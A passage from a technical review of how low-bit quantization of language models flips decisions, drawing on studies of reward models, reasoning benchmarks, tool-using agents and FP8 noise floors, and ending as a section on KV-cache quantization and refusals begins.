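| Qwen3-0.6B | NF4 | 6.83% | 133 | 71 | −2.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 9.18% | 200 | 74 | −4.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | INT4, RTN | 7.04% | 128 | 82 | −1.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 3.99% | 60 | 59 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | INT4, RTN | 3.02% | 50 | 40 | −0.34 |
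| Qwen3-8B | INT4, RTN | 1.61% | 35 | 13 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPTQ | 1.11% | 18 | 15 | −0.10 |

New errors and corrections cancelled out most clearly in the NF4 copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Of the 119 decisions that changed, 60 were new errors and 59 were corrections, so accuracy fell by 0.03 points. Such a close balance is unusual. New errors outnumbered corrections in all 24 combinations tested on the six models of the main family.

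Unbiased noise would produce this imbalance too, because a good model has more correct decisions to lose than wrong ones to fix. In the INT4 copy of Qwen3-0.6B, 2,511 comparisons on RewardBench and a second, adversarial test had margins below 2σ. The original model was right on about 2,064 of them and wrong on 447. The wrong decisions flipped more often (30.7%, against 16.1% of the right ones), but there were so few of them that the INT4 copy gained 137 correct decisions and lost 332. Random flips would likewise make a model that refuses nearly every harmful request less strict, because almost all of them would turn refusals into answers.

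The table also shows that lower output error in a layer does not guarantee fewer flips. In the eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B that Shewale and colleagues checked, GPTQ had about a third of RTN's output error but flipped more decisions. GPTQ's objective does not factor in which decisions are close.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same masking in 50 quantized models on tests of social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones.

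A flip may also have no practical effect. Shewale and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B and its NF4 copy pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 math problems. The two models picked different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, or 34.5% excluding ties for first place. But most of the differing picks reached the same answer in different words, and the final answer differed for only 4.5% of the problems.

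### Why smaller models flip more

Shewale and colleagues call the decisions with margins below 2σ the "vulnerability window." These decisions made up 88.9% to 100% of the flips in each reward model build. For NF4 copies of the Qwen3 reward models, the share of decisions inside the window fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion.

Less noise explains only part of this. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, σ fell by about a third, while the spread of the margins more than doubled. The larger model separates good replies from bad ones more clearly, so a given error can flip fewer of its decisions. Across builds, the flip rate correlated more strongly with the share of decisions inside the window (0.96) than with σ (0.78).

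The quantization method also affects which decisions rounding error can flip. In the same model, RTN with INT4 levels flipped 1.3 to 1.8 times as many decisions as NF4, even though both use 4-bit codes.

### Where the formula fails

The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 reward model builds, typically by 20–45%. For example, after estimating σ on half of the test pairs, Shewale and colleagues predicted that the NF4 copy of Qwen3-0.6B would flip 11.8% of the other half, but it flipped 7.5%. They don't explain why the formula overpredicts.

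Overestimates like these are safer than underestimates. The formula does worse with generative judges, which are chat models that name the better of two replies, "A" or "B", instead of scoring each one. Their margin is the difference between the logits of the two letters. The formula predicted too few flips in two of the six judge builds. In Qwen2.5-3B with INT4 weights, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Judges also flipped decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ, where the formula gives a chance of less than one in 700. An ordinary chat model is closer to a generative judge than to a reward model, so a wide margin probably protects it less than the formula predicts.

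Rounding probably adds more noise to some inputs than to others, so the assumption that every input gets the same amount is doubtful. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors of two methods on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82, so the methods mostly did badly on the same texts. Unusually large errors on an input can flip a decision that average noise would leave unchanged. This may partly explain the judges' unexpected flips, although Chang and colleagues did not test judges.

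Counting flips on a sample is usually a better way to check a particular build than using the formula. With 200 RewardBench problems as a sample, the sample's flip rate predicted the rate elsewhere in the benchmark with an average error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.4 for the formula. The formula was more useful for predicting flips on a different dataset. When predictions based on RewardBench were applied to a set of adversarial mathematics problems, the formula's average error was 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the plain flip rate. A flip rate depends on the questions used to measure it, and questions with wider margins have fewer flips.

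### Measuring changes in the next token

When a model writes text, each token is a decision among tens of thousands of candidates. Two measures describe how far a build's probabilities have moved from the original's. Total variation (TV) adds up the absolute differences in probability and halves the sum. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the original:

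TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where *p* is the original's probability for a token, *q* is the build's, and the sums run over all tokens. Suppose that three words have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and that quantization changes these to 42%, 48% and 10%. The first two words swap places, so the decision flips. TV is (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08, and KL is 0.0142 nats. If the shift had been half as large, to 46%, 44% and 10%, the first word would still have won. TV would have been 0.04, half as much, and KL would have been 0.0036, a quarter as much.

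Felicio compared both measures with actual flips in 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations included quantization with RTN, GPTQ and AWQ, a quantized KV cache, deleted weights or layers, and random noise. At each position, the original and the copy received the same preceding text, so a change at one token could not affect the next comparison.

The share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the average TV. The median ratio of that share to TV was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average TV of 0.05 therefore changes roughly 5% of next-token choices. This match isn't guaranteed, since Felicio proves only an upper limit on the share of changed choices for a given TV, and the copies typically reached just 16% of that limit. In tests that Felicio specified in advance, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and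 1.05 for eight models on a new set of programming texts, but was 0.91 on code for one model from outside the original group. These results do not cover FP8, which produced invalid outputs in 10 of 12 runs.

Flips grow with the square root of KL because, as in the three-word example, doubling the shift doubles TV and quadruples KL. This small-error relation from the previous section holds up to about 0.25 nats. RTN builds from 8 to 5 bits, and most at 4 bits, are within that limit. The median 4-bit build has a KL of 0.108 nats, and the median 3-bit build is a little past the limit at 0.340. The square root of the ratio between them suggests that the 3-bit build changes about 1.8 times as many tokens as the 4-bit one, or slightly more because the relation starts to underestimate flips past the limit. The median 8-bit build has a KL of only 0.0009 nats, so the 4-bit build changes about 11 times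 as many tokens as the 8-bit one.

The rule fails completely at 2 bits. KL reached 8–18 nats, but the flip rate could barely rise further because nearly every token choice had already flipped. TV still gave the number of flips to within about 25%.

Because of the square root, a drop in KL also overstates the drop in flips. Felicio compared 4-bit Gemma 3 models made with quantization-aware training to ones made by ordinary rounding. The training reduced KL to 29–57% of its level under ordinary rounding, but reduced flips only to 55–77%.

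### Why the same KL can mean different numbers of flips

KL figures from different texts are hard to compare, because an average KL of 0.04 nats corresponded to about 2.6% to 11.3% of tokens flipped, depending on the model and the text.

Average KL divergence doesn't show how the divergence is distributed across tokens. If 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01, the average is 0.01, and it is the same if one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have none. In the first case, the probabilities shift slightly at every token, so the model's choice may change wherever the top candidates were close, while in the second only one choice is at risk. Mathematics solutions resemble the second case because most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread more evenly.

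Felicio checked how often KL wrongly ranks two builds with clearly different flip rates. For the same model and text, the build with the lower KL had more flips in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 1.3% for TV. KL is therefore good for ranking builds of one model, but poor for comparing figures from separate reports.

Neither divergence nor flip rate measures whether the new choices are worse. In Gemma-3-4B, two ways of deleting weights produced the same divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

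Changes also accumulate when a model writes freely, which Felicio did not study. If each token had an independent 5% chance of flipping, 64% of 20-token replies would contain at least one changed token. The true share would be lower because real flips cluster, but a low rate per token can still change many replies, some of them only in wording.

### Does quantization shrink margins?

Everything so far treats the error as noise with no preferred direction. *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) proposes that quantization has a more systematic effect, which Khan and Tiwari describe as shrinking decision margins roughly in proportion to their size.

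The two views fit into one equation, which Shewale and colleagues also test:

new margin = c × old margin + b + noise

If *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, only the noise is left. A value of *c* below 1 shrinks all margins. This can't flip a decision by itself, because 0.6 times a positive margin is still positive, but it makes the noise more likely to flip one. With σ at 1, shrinking a margin of 2 to 1.2 raises the chance of a flip from 2.3% to 11.5%.

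An offset, *b*, shifts decisions toward one option. Suppose two decisions each have a margin of 0.5, one for option A and one for option B. With σ at 1 and no offset, each has a 31% chance of flipping. An offset of 0.5 against A raises that chance to 50% for the decision favouring A and lowers it to 16% for the one favouring B. If A is refusing and B is complying, the build will refuse less often than it would with noise alone. An offset can raise or lower the overall rate, but shrinkage adds flips on both sides.

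Shewale and colleagues found that margins shrank mainly with coarse rounding in small models. On the adversarial mathematics problems, INT4 with RTN reduced margins by 41% in Qwen3-0.6B, 20% in Qwen3-1.7B and 3% in Qwen3-8B. NF4 reduced them by 9% in the smallest model and slightly increased them in the largest. But adding *c* and *b* to the formula improved predictions on new comparisons in only 17 of 30 builds. For INT4 with RTN, where margins shrank most, it made predictions worse in five of eight builds.

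*HiFA4* (2026) also reports that quantizing the attention calculation to 4 bits narrowed the margin between the top two options, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. Random errors could explain some of this narrowing. The runner-up is the highest-scoring of several competitors, and noise tends to raise the highest score in a group even when the noise averages out to zero.

The evidence against systematic shrinkage comes from close decisions in Felicio's data, whose margins moved down about as often as up (a median of 50.4% moved down). No compression method stood out. This is a limited test of Wu and colleagues' claim, because shrinking a margin in proportion to its size hardly changes one that is already near zero. It does suggest that compression mainly adds noise to the decisions most likely to flip. Khan and Tiwari found an offset in their model, rather than pure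 noise or shrinkage. They tested only one small model, whose design differs from a chat model's, so the result may not apply to chat models.

The direction of the net shift is harder to predict than the number of flips. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones written to be persuasive. In the main family of models, NF4 caused 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones. In the second family, it caused 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones, so the quantized copies were harder to fool than the originals. INT4 with RTN made both families easier to fool, although the evidence for the second was marginal. The average margin on RewardBench fell in every build, including those that became harder to fool, so it did not predict the reversal.

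## Which abilities degrade first?

Performance on long, difficult tasks degrades first. At 4 bits, a carefully quantized model usually loses a point or two on most tests, often too little to distinguish from chance. At 3 bits, the differences are much clearer. One small reasoning model lost 13 to 21 points on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and multi-turn tool use, but 2 points on school mathematics and exam questions.

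### The Llama 3.1 family at 8 and 4 bits

Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They concluded that FP8 is effectively lossless and that well-tuned INT8, which rounds both weights and activations, lowers scores by 1–3% per task. INT4 with 16-bit activations performed about as well as INT8. Each cell below gives the scores of the 16-bit original, the FP8 build and the INT4 build, in that order.

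| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3 / 68.0 / 66.9 | 83.8 / 83.8 / 83.6 | 87.4 / 87.5 / 87.2 |
| Harder exams (MMLU-Pro) | 30.8 / 31.2 / 28.8 | 48.1 / 47.7 / 47.2 | 59.7 / 59.4 / 59.3 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 54.5 / 54.3 / 52.8 | 60.7 / 60.6 / 59.8 | 65.3 / 65.3 / 65.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.8 / 82.0 / 82.9 | 94.9 / 94.5 / 94.4 | 96.0 / 95.8 / 96.3 |
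| Hard mathematics (MATH level 5) | 15.7 / 16.5 / 14.8 | 26.1 / 28.0 / 24.4 | 38.9 / 38.8 / 37.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 77.8 / 77.2 / 76.3 | 86.4 / 87.6 / 85.7 | 87.7 / 86.8 / 88.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 67.3 / 67.3 / 67.1 | 79.7 / 80.0 / 80.5 | 86.8 / 87.0 / 85.1 |
| Long inputs (RULER) | 82.8 / 82.8 / 81.1 | 83.3 / 83.0 / 82.2 | not run |

The 8B model scored lower at INT4 on seven of the eight tests, by at most 2.0 points. The 70B model's FP8 build gained 1.9 points on hard mathematics. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model's mathematics, so chance can probably move a score by nearly as much as the largest INT4 loss in the table. These results support the claim that INT4 does little damage, but they are too noisy to show which abilities degrade first.

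A quantized model can score about the same as the original and still word its replies differently. Kurtić and colleagues compared the wording of replies to 500 prompts using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1. For the 8B model, overlap with the original was 0.66 for FP8 and 0.58 for INT4. For the 405B model, it was 0.74 for FP8 and 0.70 for INT4. Similarity in meaning, measured separately, was at least 0.94 in all four cases.

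### Multi-step mathematics

Reasoning models are a harder test of quantization because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. Kurtić and colleagues also quantized six models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model, R1. They sampled 20 replies to each problem. With FP8, every model's average score stayed within about 1% of its unquantized score.

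Quantizing to INT4 with GPTQ mainly hurt the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B. Its score fell from 30.1% to 24.6% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 84.7% to 82.5% on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems. Qwen-32B lost 1.0 points on AIME and 0.1 on MATH-500.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tests four of these models and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, at 3 bits. The table shows accuracy before and after 3-bit GPTQ. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

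| Model | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.4 → 8.9 | 17.5 → 6.3 | 30.8 → 26.3 | 85.6 → 71.6 | 84.2 → 76.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 45.6 → 30.0 | 37.7 → 27.2 | 50.0 → 41.9 | 93.2 → 91.0 | 91.1 → 90.1 |
| Llama-8B | 44.4 → 26.7 | 35.1 → 24.6 | 49.0 → 29.8 | 89.0 → 82.2 | 89.0 → 85.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 57.8 → 44.4 | 49.6 → 42.2 | 57.6 → 53.5 | 94.6 → 94.4 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
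| QwQ-32B | 76.7 → 64.4 | 62.3 → 50.4 | 63.1 → 56.1 | 97.2 → 96.8 | 95.7 → 95.4 |

The two largest models lost at most 1.3 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 but 12 to 13 points on AIME. Testing a 3-bit build only on school mathematics would therefore miss most of the damage. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between easy and hard problems. Its low-bit models lost an average of 7.16% on GSM8K but often failed completely on AIME.

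### Factual knowledge

Exam knowledge holds up much better at 3 bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) compared 16-bit, INT4 and INT3 versions of three reasoning models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 60% at 16 bits, 56% at 4 bits and 58% at 3 bits with GPTQ. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, scored 77%, 78% and 75%, and Qwen3-30B scored 80%, 80% and 78%. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

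Quantization does more damage to knowledge that the model has to reason with. On GPQA, the same Qwen3-4B builds scored 70%, 68% and 52%. It isn't clear how much of this drop comes from lost facts and how much from faulty reasoning.

In the Llama 3.1 results, TruthfulQA had the lowest retention of the seven tests in the easier group, at 96.9% for the 8B model with INT4. But its questions target popular misconceptions rather than obscure facts, and none of the seven tests separates rare facts from common ones.

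### Code

How much quantization reduces coding ability depends on the method. Kurtić and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits. On HumanEval, the original model scored 67.3%, the GPTQ version 67.1% and the AWQ version 63.0%. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the original scored 68.1%, GPTQ 65.8% and AWQ 62.8%. The two methods nearly tied on academic tests, with AWQ slightly ahead.

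The gap is much wider at 3 bits. In tests by Lian and colleagues, the original Qwen3-4B scored 92% on the MBPP coding benchmark. The INT3 versions scored 91% with ParoQuant (which rotates the weights before rounding), 88% with GPTQ, 66% with HQQ (which uses no sample text) and 41% with AWQ. The AWQ version's chains of thought averaged 49,609 tokens, compared with 4,692 for the original.

The two studies of 3-bit reasoning models have conflicting results on LiveCodeBench. Every model that Lotfi and colleagues tested lost 7 to 12 points with GPTQ. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's score rose from 15% to 22% with GPTQ and to 34% with ParoQuant. A 3-bit copy is unlikely to be twice as good at programming as its original, so the original's 15% may reflect a problem with the test setup. That setup did fail for Phi-4, which scored 0% even at 16 bits because of a format mismatch. Lotfi and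 colleagues' results are therefore better evidence.

### Long inputs and other languages

On RULER, with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, INT4 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.7 points and the 70B model's by 1.1. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*. They used 9,700 test examples and varied the input length, language, model and quantization method. At 128,000 tokens, 4-bit models performed up to 23% worse on average at retrieving information from the input, and the losses grew with input length.

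Mekala and colleagues argue that averages over many lengths can hide this effect. Averaging explains some of the conflict but probably not all of it. If RULER's score is an equal average over six lengths, each double the last, a 23% loss at only the longest length would lower the score by about 4%, but the 8B model lost only about 2%. The choice of models and 4-bit methods may account for the rest, since Mekala and colleagues found that the effect varied between models, and Kurtić and colleagues tuned their GPTQ builds carefully.

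Mekala and colleagues also found that retrieval from long inputs could drop up to five times as much in other languages as in English. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* summarises work by Marchisio and colleagues, who likewise found larger losses outside English, especially in languages with non-Latin scripts. Human raters found more damage than automatic scores indicated.

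There is less evidence at 3 bits. The Polish tool-use benchmark in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* includes 3-bit quantization, but the models it tests specialise in Polish, and the gap between Polish and English tasks was inconsistent across them.

### Instruction following

IFEval checks whether replies follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length or format. INT4 with GPTQ lowered the score by 1.5 points in the 8B Llama model and 0.7 in the 70B, and raised it by 0.3 in the 405B. An AWQ build of the 8B model scored 0.4 points above the original. Instruction following therefore seems fairly robust at 4 bits, at least for short, explicit instructions. Kurtić and colleagues did not test 3-bit builds, and the two studies of 3-bit reasoning models did not test instruction following.

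### Tool use over many steps

Lian and colleagues tested how well GPTQ-quantized models work as agents, which complete tasks by calling tools, such as a database search, and deciding what to do with the results. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), Qwen3-4B scored 52.1% at 16 bits, 50.9% at 4 bits and 31.4% at 3 bits. Qwen3-30B scored 55.9%, 54.1% and 47.3% at the same precisions. The number of tool calls hardly changed, so a drop in tool use does not explain the lower 3-bit scores.

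Final scores can hide damage at 4 bits too. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where a second model plays the customer. They ran 456 conversations for each combination of model, domain and precision. Across ten model-domain pairs, they found no reliable change in the final score between the 16-bit and INT4 versions.

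Yet in one model, Gemma-4-31B, INT4 raised the share of tool calls that named an unavailable tool from 19.5% to 38.3% on telecom tasks. Rounding only the weights to FP8 caused no such increase. Nearly all the wrong calls named real tools that only the customer could use, such as one for switching on airplane mode. The original model made the same mistakes less often, and only 3 of the INT4 model's 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the original had never tried.

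The final score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4% because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. Both versions recovered in 55% of the conversations that had a failed call. Jang and colleagues then rescored the same conversations, counting one as successful only if it had at most two failed calls. The gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. The researchers did not rerun the conversations under the stricter limit, but the result suggests that 4-bit agents are riskier where mistakes are irreversible.

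Wrong calls increased significantly in only two of the ten pairings. In the second, Qwen-3.5-27B on telecom tasks, they rose only from 0.26% to 1.21%. Showing Gemma its list of tools again after each failed call cut the INT4 build's error rate to 2.9% and raised its score to 71.3%.

Other work on agents also suggests that the effects of quantization depend on the type of task. Dong and colleagues (2025) tested compressed models on twelve agentic tasks. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), they found that 4-bit models lost 1–3% on tool use and workflow planning but 10–15% in realistic applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy even when they use tools differently and fail in different ways.

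### The order of loss at 4 and 3 bits

Lian and colleagues' results allow the most direct comparison because they cover the same models, quantization method (GPTQ) and tests at both bit-widths. The table shows the change in points from the 16-bit original, sorted by Qwen3-4B's 3-bit loss, largest first.

| Ability (test) | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | Qwen3-30B, 3 bits |
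|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn tool use (BFCL) | −1.2 | −20.7 | −1.8 | −8.6 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | −2.0 | −18.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | −3.4 | −13.4 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | −4.0 | −5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | −2.0 | −4.0 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
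| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +6.0 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | +1.0 | +7.0 | −4.0 | +2.0 |

The 4-bit results are too noisy to rank the abilities by how much they degrade. On a 100-question test, a score near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and a single AIME question changes the score by 3.3 points. At 3 bits, the three largest losses in Qwen3-4B are clearly larger than the rest, while in Qwen3-30B only the drop in tool use is.

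The R1-distilled models show the order at 4 bits more clearly because they were sampled repeatedly. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit tests and Lotfi and colleagues' 3-bit tests share four models, and both used GPTQ with groups of 128. On average, these four models lost 2.9 points on AIME, 1.8 on GPQA and 0.7 on MATH-500 at 4 bits, and 15.6, 9.0 and 5.8 at 3 bits. The order is the same at both bit widths, but the losses are five to nine times as large at 3 bits. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different AIME problems and calibration text.

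At 3 bits, even a badly damaged build loses some abilities much more than others. The INT3 AWQ build of Qwen3-4B lost 57 points on AIME and 51 on MBPP, but only 5 on GSM8K and 3 on MMLU-Pro. Failure across all abilities is more typical of 2 bits.

### Why long and difficult tasks lose most

A common explanation is that errors accumulate over long outputs. Lotfi and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. Suppose 3-bit rounding turns a fixed share of correct solutions into wrong ones for every thousand tokens of reasoning. On GSM8K, where reasoning chains were about 2,100 tokens long, average accuracy across their five models fell from 90.8% to 88.0%. That implies a loss of 1.54% of correct solutions per thousand tokens, which predicts the losses on the longer tests.

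| Test | Average chain in the original (tokens) | Predicted loss (points) | Actual loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,400 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| GPQA | 10,300 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| AIME | 14,600 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16,800 | 9.2 | 10.3 |

Length alone predicts the averages fairly well, but individual models much less well. QwQ-32B lost only 0.3 points on GSM8K, so the same calculation predicts a loss of 1.9 points on AIME, but it lost 12.3. Difficulty must also matter, probably because hard problems involve more close decisions.

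Quantization also makes reasoning chains longer. Lian and colleagues found that GPTQ lengthened Qwen3-4B's chains by an average of 12% at 4 bits and 49% at 3 bits. The extra length can cancel the gain in speed. The model took 292 seconds to complete the BBH test with INT4, compared with 285 at 16 bits.

Some of the extra reasoning makes the final answer worse. Lotfi and colleagues classified the mistakes that Qwen-1.5B made on 500 MATH problems. The original model made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it reached the right answer while reasoning but gave a different final answer or none. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. Its next-token probabilities differed most from the original's at points where the original was already uncertain, and words such as "wait" and "but" were common at those points.

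Making 50 such words less likely cut this type of error from 139 to 58 and raised accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2%. So part of the accuracy loss came from the model failing to stop on problems it could still solve. The same change also shortened the original model's reasoning, so quantization had worsened an existing tendency.

A longer task gives a quantized model more chances to make a mistake, but it may not make each decision more error-prone. In Gemma's telecom conversations, the INT4 build's rate of wrong tool calls was 1.3 to 2.0 times the original's at every stage, with no steady rise.

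The evidence that rare knowledge has narrow margins is indirect. Larger losses in languages other than English would be consistent with this idea, since most models are trained on less text in those languages, but the losses could also come from how the tokenizer splits the text. A direct test would compare common and rare facts in the same quantized model, using questions that need no reasoning.

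Zhou and colleagues' Qwen3 results, discussed earlier, show that small models lose more overall. But size protects some abilities more than others. With 3-bit GPTQ, the loss on MATH-500 shrinks from 14.0 points in Qwen-1.5B to 0.4 in QwQ-32B, while the loss on AIME shrinks only from 15.5 to 12.3. As a share of each model's original AIME score, however, the loss falls from 64% to 16%. These results are equally consistent with larger models having more redundancy and with their having wider margins on easy questions.

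Model size was a poor predictor of how much quantization increased tool-use errors. Gemma-4-31B had the largest increase, while the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B had none. Jang and colleagues found that a model's error rate before quantization was a better predictor, because models that rarely called the wrong tool had few errors to amplify. But a second Gemma model started with a high error rate, 19.3%, and rose only to 23.1%, which was not a significant change.

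### Calibration, faulty builds and scoring

Poor calibration could explain some of the conflicts between studies. Lian and colleagues compared five sources of calibration text for 3-bit GPTQ builds of Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy was 28% with Wikipedia text and 65% with the original model's own mathematical reasoning. Researchers who calibrated on Wikipedia could therefore conclude that 3-bit reasoning models are useless.

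Differences in calibration data also complicate comparisons between methods. Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on reasoning but AWQ on general text, which may have put AWQ at a disadvantage. Calibration data can't fully explain AWQ's poor results at 3 bits, however. Lian and colleagues used reasoning text for both methods, and AWQ still averaged 45.7% on reasoning tests with Qwen3-4B, compared with 67.1% for GPTQ.

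Poor quantization settings can lower even an 8-bit model's scores. Lee and colleagues found that an INT8 version of Llama-3.1-405B scored 10 points below the FP8 version on a set of academic benchmarks. Kurtić and colleagues later reduced that loss to 0.7 points with better settings.

Individual files can also score out of line with their bit width. In the Polish tool-use benchmark, the 11-billion-weight model passed 74.6% of tasks with Q5_K_M, 53.7% with Q4_K_M and 71.6% with Q3_K_M. More rounding error should not improve a model, so the dip at 4 bits could come from a faulty file or from chance. The dip was not statistically significant after near-duplicate tasks were removed and the results were corrected for multiple comparisons.

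The same benchmark shows how scoring can create a false threshold. In an early version, some correct answers had awkward decimals, so a model that rounded an intermediate result failed the task. This made the collapse appear to begin between 4 and 3 bits. With better-chosen numbers, it began between 3 and 2 bits.

The scoring method can change which version scores higher. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered from temporary tool failures. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B led by 28.3 points on overall success. When the scoring required strictly formatted output, the 4-bit version led by 15.0 points on the same logs, because the 8-bit version broke the format rules far more often.

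## Is FP8 itself harmless?

FP8 does little harm when it rounds only a model's weights and activations, though in a controlled test it still changed about 2% of decisions. An FP8 KV cache is riskier. It does little harm to many models but can badly damage some Qwen models, especially when it uses the E5M2 format.

### FP8 against restarts and software changes

Two runs of the same model can produce different results even if neither is quantized. Different software or a different number of requests processed together can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which shifts the scores slightly. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures how much of the difference between a quantized model and its original comes from such causes.

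The test used Cloudflare's Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion), the two models mentioned earlier that choose from a list of options. Both answered the same 2,400 questions under every condition, on one Nvidia desktop machine. The FP8 and NVFP4 builds rounded both weights and activations and ran in vLLM. The Q8_0 build (llama.cpp's 8-bit integer format) and the Q4_K_M build rounded only the weights and ran in llama.cpp.

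| What changed | Decisions changed, Clef-flash | Decisions changed, Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the original, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the original, vLLM | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of the FP8 build | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of the NVFP4 build | 20 | 22 |
| Serving program | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| GPU routine for one layer type | 10 | 14 |
| Rounding to Q8_0 | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
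| Rounding to FP8 | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| Rounding to Q4_K_M | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| Rounding to NVFP4 | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that FP8 would change no more decisions than restarting the original does, but this was wrong for both models. FP8 changed about two to two and a half times as many decisions as the largest other cause, and the 4-bit builds changed four to seven times as many. These ratios are rough because most builds were restarted only once, and the differences between runs can vary. For example, a third run of Clef's NVFP4 build differed from the second on only 4 decisions, but from the first on 22.

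FP8 also changed more decisions than Q8_0. This fits the earlier calculation that 8-bit integers are more accurate than FP8 when few values share a scale. The FP8 build also had activation error. FP8 is therefore an imperfect stand-in for the original model. It changed a quarter to two fifths as many decisions as NVFP4.

FP8 mostly changes close decisions. Across all 31,275 public test questions, the highest probability Clef-flash gave to a decision that a build then changed was 0.663 for Q8_0, 0.867 for FP8, 0.941 for Q4_K_M and 0.969 for NVFP4. Clef gave its answer a probability of at least 90% on 19,233 questions. Q8_0 and FP8 changed none of these answers, while Q4_K_M changed 4 and NVFP4 changed 28.

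FP8 had little effect on accuracy because many of the changed answers cancelled out. The FP8 build of Clef-flash gave a different answer from the original on 374 questions. Of these, 193 went from right to wrong, 129 went from wrong to right, and 52 went from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by 0.20 points. Some of these changes came from the switch to a different serving program. Clef's FP8 build changed 520 answers with no measurable loss of accuracy.

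In one test, however, the FP8 build of Clef-flash recognised 0.66 percentage points fewer of the requests that fit none of the listed options, although the confidence interval only just excludes zero. The 4-bit builds changed 2.0–2.6% of these decisions, but the changes went in both directions, so their recognition rate did not measurably fall.

These models pick labels and don't write replies, so the results don't directly measure refusals. Both models come from the same family and ran on the same type of hardware.

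### The KV cache and refusals

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. It kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cached keys and values, mostly in a simulation with evenly spaced levels and a separate scale for each token. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

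Their main measure is the conditional flip:

conditional flip = requests the original refuses but the build answers / requests the original refuses

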